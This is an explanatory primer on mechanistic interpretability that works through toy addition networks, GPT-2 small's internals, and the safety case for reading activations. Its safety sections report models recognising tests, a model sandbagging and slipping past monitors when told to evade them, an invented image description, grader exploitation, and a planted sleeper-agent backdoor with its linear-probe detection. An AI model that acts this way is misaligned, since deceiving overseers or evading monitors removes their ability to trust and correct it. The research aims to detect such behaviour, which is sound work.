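# Mechanistic interpretability with small language models: an introduction for AI safety researchers

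## What does mechanistic interpretability try to explain, and what is inside a small language model?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs. A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights little by little until the function performs well on examples. Nobody writes down the procedure that the finished network will follow, so its engineers can inspect every weight and still be unable to explain, in terms a person could check, how the network gets from a question to an answer.

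Researchers in the field look for that missing description inside the network by studying what information its internal numbers carry (its representations) and how each stage turns its input numbers into its output numbers (its computations). In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared this work to reconstructing readable source code from a compiled program.

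*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field written with AI safety in mind, sets two criteria for mechanistic interpretability. The analysis has to engage with the model's internals, and it has to support causal claims through interventions. To intervene, a researcher stops the network partway through a run, changes an internal value, and lets the run continue with the new value. Suppose a researcher notices that an internal number goes up whenever the text mentions a country. This is only an observation, and the number may be a by-product that no later stage uses. If changing the number also changes what the model outputs about countries, the researcher has evidence that the model uses it.

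### Two networks that add

Behavioural testing and input attribution take less work than mechanistic interpretability. In behavioural testing, researchers give a model inputs and score its outputs. In input attribution, they estimate how much each part of the input influenced the output, often from the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if one input value changed slightly. A small arithmetic problem shows how much researchers can learn from each method.

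In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer versions of the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to add two whole numbers and keep the remainder after division by 59. A clock face does the same with 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. With 59 possible values for each number, there are only 3,481 questions, and researchers can test a network on all of them. If two networks answer every question correctly, comparing their answers cannot distinguish them.

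Both networks that Zhong and colleagues examined had learned to arrange the numbers around circles, but they used the circles differently. On one circle, the number $a$ becomes the point $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$, where $w$ fixes the spacing. The first network, a standard transformer, used the Clock algorithm, which adds the angles $wa$ and $wb$ much as one turns the hand of a clock. Adding angles requires multiplying coordinates, since $\cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb = \cos w(a+b)$, and the attention part of a transformer can supply the multiplication. The network's score for a candidate answer $c$ is then $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is largest when $c$ is the correct sum.

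In the second network the researchers had held attention constant, which took the multiplication away. That network averaged the two points. On a twelve-hour dial, the midpoint between 10 and 3 lies in the direction of half past twelve, and the midpoint between 5 and 8 lies directly opposite, towards half past six. Both pairs add up to 1. Every pair that adds up to 1 has its midpoint on that same line through the centre, so finding the line is enough to find the answer, and the lines for the different answers cut the dial into slices. Hence the name, the Pizza algorithm. It has to treat opposite slices alike, which takes an absolute value, an easy operation for the rest of the network. It also has a weak spot. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre of the dial, which lies on every line at once. The formula for the score shows the same thing:

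$$\left|\cos \tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w(a+b-c)$$

The extra factor at the front shrinks towards zero as the two inputs approach opposite sides of the circle. The network compensates by using several circles with different spacings, so two inputs that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on another.

Attribution partly distinguishes the two networks. In the Pizza network, the gradients for the two inputs pointed almost the same way, with an average similarity of 99.37%, against 33.36% in the Clock network. This symmetry rules out the Clock algorithm for the Pizza network, since multiplication would make the gradients unequal, but it doesn't show what the network does instead. The raw scores also help a tester who can see them, because in the Pizza network the score of the correct answer depended on the difference between the inputs.

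To identify the mechanism, Zhong and colleagues edited the networks to leave only one circle. The Pizza network's accuracy then fell to zero at particular differences between the inputs, as its formula predicts, while the Clock network's accuracy did not vary with the difference. The Pizza network answered 32.8% of questions correctly with one circle and 91.4% with three, while the Clock network reached 100% with three. On each isolated circle, the Pizza formula explained more than 99% of the variation in the Pizza network's scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

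In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued that these two algorithms are low-level versions of a single one. In their account, every network trained on modular addition uses a handful of circles. Each circle narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the correct sum is the one candidate that all the circles share. The number of circles a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. They compare the two versions to a textbook search procedure that one programmer implements with a linked list and another with a queue. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) similarly hypothesizes that the networks compute the same geometric map but differ in the intermediate steps.

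These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they answer different questions. Predicting what deleting a circle will do requires the lower-level account, since the two networks respond differently to the deletion. The higher-level account better explains why both networks succeed. Anyone explaining a network therefore has to state the level at which the explanation applies, and judging when two explanations count as the same is itself a research problem. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a way to detect that two models share an interpretation without first working out what the interpretation is.

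### The claims of "Zoom In", and a name with several meanings

The programme behind this kind of work took shape in *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay about InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. After spending thousands of hours studying the network's individual neurons, Olah and colleagues made three claims. The first is that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions, meaning weighted combinations of neurons in a layer. The second is that weights connect features to form circuits. The third, which they called universality, is that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks".

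Their best-studied feature is the curve detector. An early layer of InceptionV1 contains neurons that respond to curved edges with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each neuron responds to a different orientation, and together they cover the full circle. To test this, the researchers drew artificial curves and found that each neuron fired when a curve was near its expected orientation, and hardly at all for straight lines. When they rotated images, one detector stopped firing as the detector for the next orientation started.

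The corresponding circuit connects cruder curve detectors in an earlier layer to the full detectors. The positive weights between two detectors of the same orientation lie along an arc, so the later neuron fires when short matching pieces appear all along a curve. Weights from detectors of the opposite orientation are negative. The team read this procedure off the weights, then set all the weights of a fresh copy by hand. The copy closely mimicked the original neurons, which is unusually good evidence that they had read the procedure correctly.

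Olah and colleagues called the claims speculative and compared them with three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the last of which was badly wrong. Six years later, the claims have a mixed record. Barez and colleagues treat the idea that features are directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. The addition networks fit this idea less well, because they represent a number as a position on a circle, which takes two directions to describe.

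Universality has held up least well. The original evidence, which the essay itself describes as anecdotal, was that curve detectors and one other simple feature appeared in four families of image network. Barez and colleagues find support for a weak version, in which models converge on similar algorithms or recurring patterns of computation, but much less for a strong version, in which the internal representations themselves converge. The Clock and the Pizza first looked like a counterexample, but McCracken and colleagues have argued that they fit the weak version. Without some universality, what a researcher learns from one small model need not hold for any other, and researchers would have to investigate each important model from scratch.

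The meaning of the field's name has also drifted. According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), Chris Olah coined the term to distinguish the analysis of circuits from saliency maps, the then-dominant technique of highlighting the pixels that influenced an image classifier. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe four current uses. In the narrow technical use, work is mechanistic only if it identifies causal mechanisms inside the model. The broad technical use covers any study of a model's internals. The other two uses are cultural: "mechanistic" can mean any work from a particular community with roots in AI safety, or all interpretability research.

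Some researchers want a stricter definition of mechanistic interpretability. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) limits the field to explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) defines these terms to mean that an explanation concerns the network itself rather than the surrounding software, refers to things that really exist in the model, gives a step-by-step causal chain, and makes testable predictions. Usage has mostly become looser, however. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) notes that researchers now often class probing as mechanistic, although it predates the field and in its basic form only tests whether information is present in a model's activations. A paper with "mechanistic" in its title may therefore not include any interventions, so a newcomer has to check.

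### One sentence through GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small is the smallest of a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019. Given some text, such as "The capital of France is", it assigns a score to every possible next token.

The software first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list of 50,257. This prompt becomes five tokens: "The", " capital", " of", " France" and " is", with each space included in the token that follows it. The software splits rarer words into several tokens. After this step, the model works only with numbers.

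The model looks up each token's embedding, a row of 768 numbers, in a table. A second table has a row of the same length for each of 1,024 possible positions. The model adds the token's row to the row for its position, so the same token starts with a different vector at each position. The prompt is now five vectors of 768 numbers each.

Each of these vectors starts a residual stream, a running vector that the model keeps for one token position. The streams pass through 12 layers, each with an attention part followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a simple feed-forward network). Each part computes something from the stream and adds the result back. The stream's width stays at 768 throughout. Researchers say that a component "reads from" and "writes to" the stream, meaning that it multiplies by one matrix on the way in and another on the way out.

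At the start, the stream above " is" contains nothing about France. It holds the embedding of " is" and the fact that this is the fifth position. Attention is the only part of the model that carries information from one position to another, so if the prediction after " is" depends on the country, some attention head has to bring the country there. Each layer has 12 heads, which makes 144 in all. A head multiplies the stream at each position by three matrices to get three shorter vectors of 64 numbers: a query, a key and a value. How strongly position $t$ draws on position $t'$ depends on the dot product of the query at $t$ with the key at $t'$, divided by 8, the square root of 64. A function called the softmax turns these raw scores into positive fractions that add up to 1. The model can draw only on the current position and earlier ones, so " is" has all five tokens available and " capital"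 just two. Leaving out constant terms, the head then adds this to the stream at position $t$:

$$\sum_{t' \le t} A_{t,t'}\, W_O W_V\, x_{t'}$$

Here $x_{t'}$ is the (normalised) stream at position $t'$, $A_{t,t'}$ is the fraction of attention that position $t'$ gets from position $t$, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the matrices that produce the value and convert it back to 768 numbers. The pattern $A$ determines which positions the head copies from, and the product $W_O W_V$ determines what it copies. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the two can be studied separately.

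The MLP part works on each position alone. In GPT-2 small it has 3,072 neurons per layer. A neuron takes the dot product of the stream with its 768 input weights, adds a constant, and passes the result through a curve that flattens most negative values to nearly zero and leaves large positive values almost unchanged. The outcome is one number, the neuron's activation. The neuron's 768 output weights, multiplied by that number, go back into the stream. For the whole layer:

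$$\text{MLP}(h) = W_2\, \sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

where $\sigma$ is the curve. The curve is essential, since without it the two matrices would collapse into one. Barez and colleagues describe a rough division of labour in which attention routes and combines information across positions, while MLPs transform it and often retrieve facts.

The model applies layer normalisation before every attention part and every MLP part, and once more at the end. Layer normalisation takes a copy of the stream, subtracts its average, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset to each of the 768 entries. This keeps the numbers in a workable range. The stream itself stays unnormalised.

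After the twelfth layer, the model takes the final vector for the token " is", normalises it, and computes its dot product with one vector of 768 numbers for each token in the vocabulary. This step is called the unembedding, and GPT-2 reuses its embedding table for it. The results are 50,257 logits, one score per possible next token. To get probabilities, the model raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, so if " Paris" scores 3 points above " Rome", it is about 20 times as probable, whatever the other tokens score.

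A model this small may well rank " the" or " a" above any city, and both are grammatical continuations. Researchers therefore often measure the logit difference, which is the logit of a correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer, here " Paris" minus " Rome". This isolates the part of the behaviour that concerns geography.

The model has about 124 million weights. The token table has 38.6 million and the position table has 0.8 million. The twelve layers have about 85 million in total, or about 7.1 million each, with roughly a third of each layer's weights in attention and two thirds in the MLP.

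### Why the additions matter

Because every component adds its result to the stream and none overwrites it, the final vector at any position is a plain sum:

$$h_{12} = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{12} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding and the other terms are what each layer's two parts wrote at that position. The attention term splits further. Code usually stacks the outputs of the 12 heads and multiplies them by one large matrix, but Elhage and colleagues show that this equals running each head by itself and adding up the results. Constants aside, the final vector in GPT-2 small is therefore the sum of 157 vectors: one embedding, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs.

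The unembedding is a dot product, and the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products. So the preference for " Paris" over " Rome" splits up as well:

$$\text{logit difference} = \frac{1}{s} \sum_{i=1}^{157} (u_{\text{Paris}} - u_{\text{Rome}}) \cdot c_i + \text{constant}$$

Here $c_i$ is the output of component $i$, $u$ is a token's unembedding vector (with the fixed parts of the last normalisation folded in), and $s$ is the number that the last normalisation divided by on this run. To use invented figures, a single head in the ninth layer might account for 1.8 of a logit difference of 3.0. A breakdown of this kind narrows a question about 124 million weights to a few components.

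The first term of the sum is the direct path from the embedding to the unembedding. A transformer with no layers would have only this term, and the best it could do is learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack", an example from Elhage and colleagues. In the France prompt, the direct path can only contribute a prediction of what follows " is", so everything specific to France has to come from the other 156 terms.

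One limit of this breakdown is that the divisor $s$ depends on the whole vector, so removing one component changes the shares of all the others. A more serious limit is that the breakdown doesn't show how each component's output depends on earlier components. The head in the ninth layer read from a stream that eight earlier layers had already written to, so an MLP in the second layer might contribute almost nothing directly and still have produced everything the head copied. Multiplying the earlier component's output weights by the later one's input weights shows how much of the earlier component's output the later one can read. Elhage and colleagues call these products virtual weights.

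The residual stream is also crowded, because by halfway through GPT-2 small, six layers with a total of 18,432 MLP neurons have written into its 768 dimensions. What they wrote stays there unless a later component cancels it out. The 768 coordinates don't mean anything individually, since rotating the whole space, and every matrix that touches it to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged (normalisation aside). MLP neurons are different because the activation function $\sigma$ acts on each of them separately, which gives some reason to look at them one at a time. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions.

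### Weights, activations, features and circuits

Everything inside the model is either a weight or an activation. Weights are the 124 million numbers that training produced, and they are the same for every prompt. Activations are the numbers that the model computes on a particular prompt, including the residual streams, the queries and keys, the outputs of the neurons, and the logits. The fractions in an attention pattern are activations too, although many authors call them "attention weights". A claim based on weights alone, like the account of the curve detectors, covers every input but is hard to work out. Activations are easy to collect, but a claim based on them may hold only for the prompts that researchers tested.

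Researchers define "feature" in different ways. Neel Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* defines it as a property of the input, but calls the idea fuzzy and relies on examples, such as the text being Python code or a token being the last one in the phrase "Eiffel Tower". Barez and colleagues instead place the feature inside the model, as a geometric structure in the space of activations that both predicts a concept and has a causal effect on its expression. In practice, people switch between these definitions and use "feature" to mean a property of the input that the model represents internally, often as a direction.

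In the France prompt, a candidate feature is "this token names a country". If a direction $d$ represents this feature, the dot product of $d$ with the residual stream should be high at " France" and low at " of". It should also be high at Peru, Japan and other countries the researcher didn't use to find $d$. Researchers can check this by observation. They can also intervene by adding $d$ to the residual stream at some other word, which should push the model towards treating that word as a country.

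A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that together carry out a particular computation. For this prompt, we might guess that MLPs in the early layers add information about the capital at the position of " France", that an attention head in a later layer copies this information to the position of " is", and that the unembedding turns it into a high logit for " Paris". GPT-2 small may do something else, but this guess names the parts and the connections between them, as a claim about a circuit should, and each connection can be tested by experiment. If the guess is right, stopping that head from copying out of " France" should shrink the gap between " Paris" and " Rome". One well-established circuit in language models uses two attention heads, the second called an induction head, to continue a sequence that has occurred before.

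Some circuits describe a task across a whole set of prompts and others describe a single prompt, so it helps to check which kind a paper presents. According to Nanda's glossary, nearly every part of a model contributes a little to nearly everything, so a circuit always leaves something out. What it can safely leave out depends on the question and on how the behavior is measured. Explaining why the model ranks " Paris" above " Rome" takes fewer parts than explaining why it ranks " Paris" above all 50,256 alternatives.

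### Basic terms

| Term | Meaning | In GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Token | A word, piece of a word or punctuation mark that the model handles as one unit | 50,257 possible tokens |
| Weight | A number that training has fixed | About 124 million |
| Activation | A number, or vector of numbers, that the network computes while processing a particular input | New for every prompt |
| Embedding | The vector with which a token enters the model | 768 numbers, plus a position vector of the same length |
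| Residual stream | The running vector for each token position, which every layer reads from and adds to | 768 numbers per position |
| Attention head | A component that moves information from earlier token positions to the current one | 12 per layer, 64 dimensions each |
| MLP neuron | One hidden unit in the feed-forward part of a layer | 3,072 per layer |
| Layer normalisation | A rescaling of the stream before a component reads it | Twice per layer and once at the end |
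| Unembedding | The step that turns the final residual stream into scores for tokens | Shares its table with the embedding |
| Logit | The score of a possible next token before conversion to a probability | 50,257 per position |
| Logit difference | The logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong answer | " Paris" minus " Rome" |
| Feature | A property of the input that the model represents internally, often as a direction; the definition is disputed | Candidate: "this token names a country" |
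| Circuit | A subset of components and connections that together carry out a particular computation | The pair of heads that continues a repeated sequence |

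## Why do safety researchers look inside models, and why begin with small ones?

AI developers judge whether a model is safe to release mainly by testing its behaviour. They give it dangerous requests, long tasks and deliberate traps, and they score what it does. This is sound as long as behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use. Many safety researchers doubt that it always will, and their argument for looking inside models has four premises:

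1. Tests cover only a small part of the situations a model will meet.
2. Models with different internal mechanisms can give the same answers on those tests.
3. A model may recognise a test and behave differently in it.
4. The reasoning a model writes down may not match the computation that produces its answer.

They conclude that developers need evidence other than the model's outputs, and that its internal activations can supply some. This conclusion also depends on the assumption that researchers can read activations well enough to learn something the outputs don't reveal. Most serious criticism of the field concerns that assumption.

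### What tests can miss

Researchers could test the addition networks on every possible question, but GPT-2 small accepts about $10^{47}$ different ten-token prompts, so a test set can cover only a tiny fraction of them. Still, if a model passes $n$ tests drawn at random from real use, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below roughly $3/n$. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the true rate could still be 3 in 10,000, and a model that handles ten million requests a day would then fail 3,000 times a day. The formula also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which nobody can guarantee for situations that haven't come up yet.

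Test scores can mislead for more mundane reasons too. Developers train models on text from the web, which often includes the tests. According to Barez and colleagues, even a single copy of a benchmark in the training data can inflate a model's score. They add that if a model keeps learning after release, its test results describe an earlier version.

The Clock and Pizza networks illustrated the second premise by doing the same sums in different ways. With language models, researchers usually worry that a model has learned a shortcut instead of a general rule. Suppose one model declines to help with a poison because it represents the harm in the request, and another declines because the request contains the poison's name. Both pass a test in which every request names a poison, but only the first would also decline if a user described the poison without naming it. A tester who thought of this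 could add such requests and tell the two models apart without looking inside them. So the premise is partly an argument for better tests, and it supports interpretability when testers can't think of the requests that would reveal the difference.

### Models that recognise a test

More tests won't help much if a model behaves well because it has recognised the test. Models sometimes write in their reasoning that a scenario looks artificial, and testers can search for such remarks. But a model might also represent this internally without writing it down.

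Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues looked for cases of this kind in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). Their method uses two modified copies of the model. The first writes a short description of an activation vector, and the second tries to rebuild the vector from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, which pushes the first copy to put information from the vector into its text.

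Some of these descriptions mentioned a suspicion of being tested when the model's output did not. Nobody can check this against the model's true beliefs, so the researchers tested whether such descriptions became more or less common when expected. They appeared more often for test transcripts than for real conversations, and less often after the team made the tests more realistic. The descriptions can also contain invented details. Given a text about a historical dynasty, for example, a description might name a king the text doesn't mention. The researchers therefore trusted themes that recur across neighbouring tokens more than any single detail.

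A model's suspicion that it is being tested may also change what it does. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a later model, describes an experiment on 200 test scenarios. The testers recorded the model's activations on prompts about being tested or watched and on matched prompts without that content, then used the difference as a direction. They pushed the model's activations away from that direction while it worked through the scenarios. Misaligned behaviour, including deception and cooperation with misuse, rose moderately.

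The experiment's controls weaken the result. Pushing the activations away from irrelevant directions, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving, mostly had the same kind of effect, though a smaller one. The intervention also made the model's output worse in general. Anthropic tentatively suggests that awareness of evaluation may make the model modestly more honest and thorough. This supports a mild form of the third premise, but it is far from showing that the model's good behaviour is an act.

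Internal measurements can also help testers build better tests. In the same system card, Anthropic compared real coding sessions by its employees with simulated sessions based on them. About 30% of the simulated sessions scored at or below the median real session on a measure of test awareness based on the model's activations. That share would be 50% if the activations didn't distinguish simulated sessions from real ones.

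### When written reasoning leaves things out

The leading models of 2026 write out a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning in ordinary language, before they answer or act. Developers use automated monitors to check these passages for signs of misbehaviour. This requires no interpretability tools, and a plan is much easier to read in English than in a vector. The method works only while the passages contain the relevant information. OpenAI calls this property monitorability. By the company's definition, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, monitorability declines when the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour.

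In September 2026, OpenAI reported such a decline. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra states that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

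Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, so it is more about what Astra can do than what it tends to do. In OpenAI's other evaluations, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text. The company still concluded that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading the chain of thought.

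Anthropic ran a more direct test for hidden codes in Opus 4.8. It had another model paraphrase about 9,000 passages of mathematical reasoning, which should destroy any code carried by the choice of words or punctuation. It then trained one copy of the base model on the originals and another on the paraphrases. The two copies did about equally well at mathematics, so the useful content of the passages was probably visible to a human reader.

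However, readable reasoning can still be incomplete. In one case from the Opus 4.8 system card, a user asked the model to describe an image that was missing. The model invented a description, and its chain of thought never mentioned that there was no image. Yet a feature that Anthropic had labelled "missing attachment" was active inside the model.

Anthropic also sampled tens of thousands of episodes from the model's training and applied the description method to 50 random tokens in each, looking for signs that the model was reasoning about the grader, the system that scores its work. In around 5% of episodes, it found such signs even though neither the prompt nor the model's writing had mentioned grading. Signs that the model was adapting its behaviour to exploit the grader appeared in 0.5% of episodes, and many of these may have been harmless. Anthropic calls the results preliminary and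 doesn't trust the exact rates.

Training could make written reasoning less informative. If the reward depends on the chain of thought, a model can earn more of it by writing more acceptable reasoning without changing its behaviour. Developers therefore try to keep the chain of thought hidden from the reward function. But according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic reported that a technical error affecting three of its models had exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function.

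Changing a model's architecture could have a similar effect. Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes activations through the same layers several times, so the model can do more computation before it writes anything. The experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. They expected other companies to take the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning by reading its text.

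### Sleeper agents, and a probe made from two sentences

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues built a "sleeper agent", a model that would pass ordinary safety tests but still be dangerous. They trained it to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour. Barez and colleagues suggest that this is because the model behaves well without the 2024 trigger, so there is little for training to correct. Adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, often made the model better at hiding the behaviour.

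A follow-up study by Anthropic tested whether the model's activations could expose it. The researchers paired a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?", with the answer "no" and then with the answer "yes". They recorded the activations at the last token of each text in a middle layer and subtracted one vector from the other. The resulting direction served as a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a property from the activations. To score a new prompt, they took the dot product of its last-token activation with this direction.

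Neither text mentioned dates, code or security flaws. Yet the probe could distinguish coding prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour from harmless ones. It gave a randomly chosen dangerous prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one 99.3% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The probe used only the prompt, so a monitor could have raised an alarm before the model wrote any code.

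The probe worked almost too well, so the team looked for the reason. The same probe found nothing in a version of the model without the hidden behaviour, but the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%. The difference between prompts that would and wouldn't trigger the behaviour was so prominent in the activations that even a randomly chosen direction could detect it. Anthropic warned that its own procedure for inserting the behaviour may have made the difference so prominent. A model that became deceptive without anyone intending it might look quite different inside, and according to *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, simple probes do not generalise to unintended deception.

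The experiment establishes that activations can contain safety-relevant information that the outputs don't yet show. Researchers still don't know how often this will hold for behaviour that nobody planted.

### Is the search misguided?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott (2025) suggest that the field may be looking for explanations that do not exist. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind is about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model. A short explanation must therefore leave out a great deal, and what it leaves out will be the odd cases that fit no simple rule, which are often the ones where something goes wrong.

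They add that scientists don't study other complex systems this way. Meteorologists, for example, forecast the weather without following every molecule. The authors would rather start from large patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering.

The AI Frontiers essay also reviews the field's record. In a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, DeepMind researchers worked for months to find a group of components that seemed to carry out one specific task, but those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Another example is the sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into more readable parts. Google DeepMind made work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority in 2025, after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

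The argument about size is convincing against attempts to explain an entire large model, but weaker against narrow questions. For example, researchers might ask whether a model's activations distinguish a test from real use. This is close to a yes-or-no question for each prompt, and they can answer it without summarising terabytes of weights. The point about odd cases is harder to answer, because a probe that researchers have checked on ordinary prompts may fail on the unusual prompt that matters.

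The field's record is more mixed than the essay suggests. The baseline that beat sparse autoencoders was a linear probe, which also uses the model's activations. Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity to see what happens, so it counts as mechanistic by Barez and colleagues' two criteria. Part of the dispute is about how closely to examine a model's internals. Still, Barez and colleagues concede that it is largely untested whether understanding a model helps make it safer.

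Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of the field's founding figures, has moved closer to the critics' view. In 2025 he wrote that he no longer believed interpretability was the realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. Current tools miss things, and researchers have no known correct answers to check their explanations against. He also stressed that it is very hard to prove that a model lacks something. Finding a mechanism for deception would be informative, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that none exists, because the search may have missed it. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast, reported that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead".

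Nanda considers behavioural tests unreliable too, at least for systems much more capable than people, and recommends using several imperfect safeguards together. A probe that needs little compute could run on every conversation and, when it fires, trigger a slower check that needs more. For example, if two hypothetical checks each miss 20% of dangerous cases and their mistakes are independent, only 4% of those cases get past both. If they miss the same cases, the second check adds nothing. A probe that is no more accurate than a behavioural test can therefore still be useful if it makes different mistakes.

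The safety case for interpretability is more defensible when it is treated as a second safeguard alongside chain-of-thought monitoring. In 2025, Nanda thought that monitoring the chain of thought was probably a better first investment than interpretability. OpenAI's figures for Astra make monitoring look less dependable than it did then. That makes a second safeguard more valuable, but it doesn't make interpretability more accurate.

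### Why learners begin with small models

The models in these safety reports are poorly suited to learning the methods because their developers don't publish the weights. An outsider can't record Claude's activations or repeat Anthropic's interventions on them. With an open model, anyone can read and overwrite every internal value.

Small open models also need little computing power. The 124 million weights of GPT-2 small take up about half a gigabyte at four bytes each, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Removing each of its 144 attention heads in turn takes 144 runs per prompt, and removing every pair takes 10,296. A hypothetical model with 100 layers of 100 heads would have about 50 million pairs, and each run would take far more computation. Speed matters a great deal to beginners because most first guesses about a mechanism are wrong. Someone who gets an answer in seconds can test and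 discard several guesses in an afternoon.

In the smallest models, researchers can sometimes check an entire mechanism. In a transformer with two layers of 12 attention heads and no MLPs, once the attention patterns are fixed, information can travel from the input to the output along 169 paths: one direct path, 24 through a single head, and 144 through one head in each layer. A person could go through them all. GPT-2 small has about 23 trillion such paths, ignoring its MLPs, and is far too big for anyone to have explained all of it.

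| Model type | Parameters | Good for | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-only toy models | About 1 million per layer at a width of 512, plus the token tables | Following a complete mechanism through the weights | No MLPs, and weak at language |
| TinyStories models | About 1 to 33 million | Studying grammar and simple plots in a model that writes coherent text | Trained only on simple children's stories |
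| GPT-2 small | 124 million | Repeating well-known experiments and comparing results | Doesn't reliably follow instructions |
| Pythia | 70 million to 12 billion in the main set | Watching a mechanism form during training, and comparing sizes | Not trained as a chat assistant |
| Small open chat models, such as the smaller Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models | About 0.3 to 4 billion | Studying refusal, flattery and, in Qwen3, written reasoning | Too large for a complete explanation |

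In 2023, Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li used larger models to write short stories with the vocabulary of a three- or four-year-old, then trained very small models, the TinyStories models, on those stories. Because the stories are so narrow in scope, a network much smaller than GPT-2 small can produce fluent and mostly sensible text. A learner can use one of these models to study, for instance, how a model keeps track of which character has the ball, with far fewer components to search.

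Pythia is a family of models from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. EleutherAI saved 154 checkpoints of each model, which are copies of its weights at different points in training, while most research models are available only in their finished state. The models were all trained on the same data in the same order. If a head in the finished model copies names, a researcher can search the checkpoints to find when it started to do so and whether the model's performance improved at the same time.

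Gemma 3 and Qwen3 were both released in 2025, so neither is new as of October 2026. This hardly matters for a first investigation, because published results and ready-made tools for the exact model help a learner more than the extra ability of a later release.

The disadvantage of starting small is that the smallest models do few of the things that worry safety researchers. A two-layer toy model, for example, has no plans to conceal, and GPT-2 small was never trained to refuse dangerous requests, so it has no refusal mechanism to find. Small chat models do refuse requests and sometimes flatter their users, but the reports described above, of models recognizing tests without saying so and evading monitors, concern some of the most capable models in the world.

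Researchers can narrow this gap by deliberately training a worrying behaviour into a small model, as Hubinger and colleagues did with a larger one. The small model takes little compute to study, and the researchers know exactly what behaviour they planted. But as with the sleeper agents, a planted behaviour may be much easier to find than one that arises by itself.

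## How can one read what a model represents?

GPT-2 small computes several hundred thousand activations when it processes the five tokens of "The capital of France is". Researchers have several ways to work out what these activations represent, and the simpler ones take a few lines of code. These methods are observational, so they can show that information is present in the activations but not that the model uses it. For several of them, the inventors also ran interventions as a check.

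### Attention patterns and top-activating examples

Attention patterns are the easiest activations to inspect because they are already fractions that add up to 1. Plotting software draws one grid per head, with a row for each token and a column for each token it can attend to. If the row for " is" had 0.8 in the column for " France", for example, the head would be a candidate for carrying information about the country.

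The attention pattern shows where a head copies from, but not what it copies. The head adds $0.8\,W_O W_V\,x_{\text{France}}$ to the stream at " is", and if that vector is very short, the head has little effect despite the attention weight of 0.8. Many heads attend mostly to the first token of a text, whatever it is, and researchers usually take this to mean that the head adds little at the current position. By the middle layers, the stream at " France" contains more than the word itself, because earlier heads have copied information from other tokens into it. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that attention weights correlate only weakly with causal importance.

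To interpret a single neuron, researchers usually start by running the model on a large collection of text, recording the neuron's activation at every token, and reading the passages where it was highest, called the neuron's top-activating examples. Researchers who inspected neurons by hand in 2015 and 2016, in an older type of language model, found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. The same procedure works for any direction, with the dot product in place of the neuron's activation.

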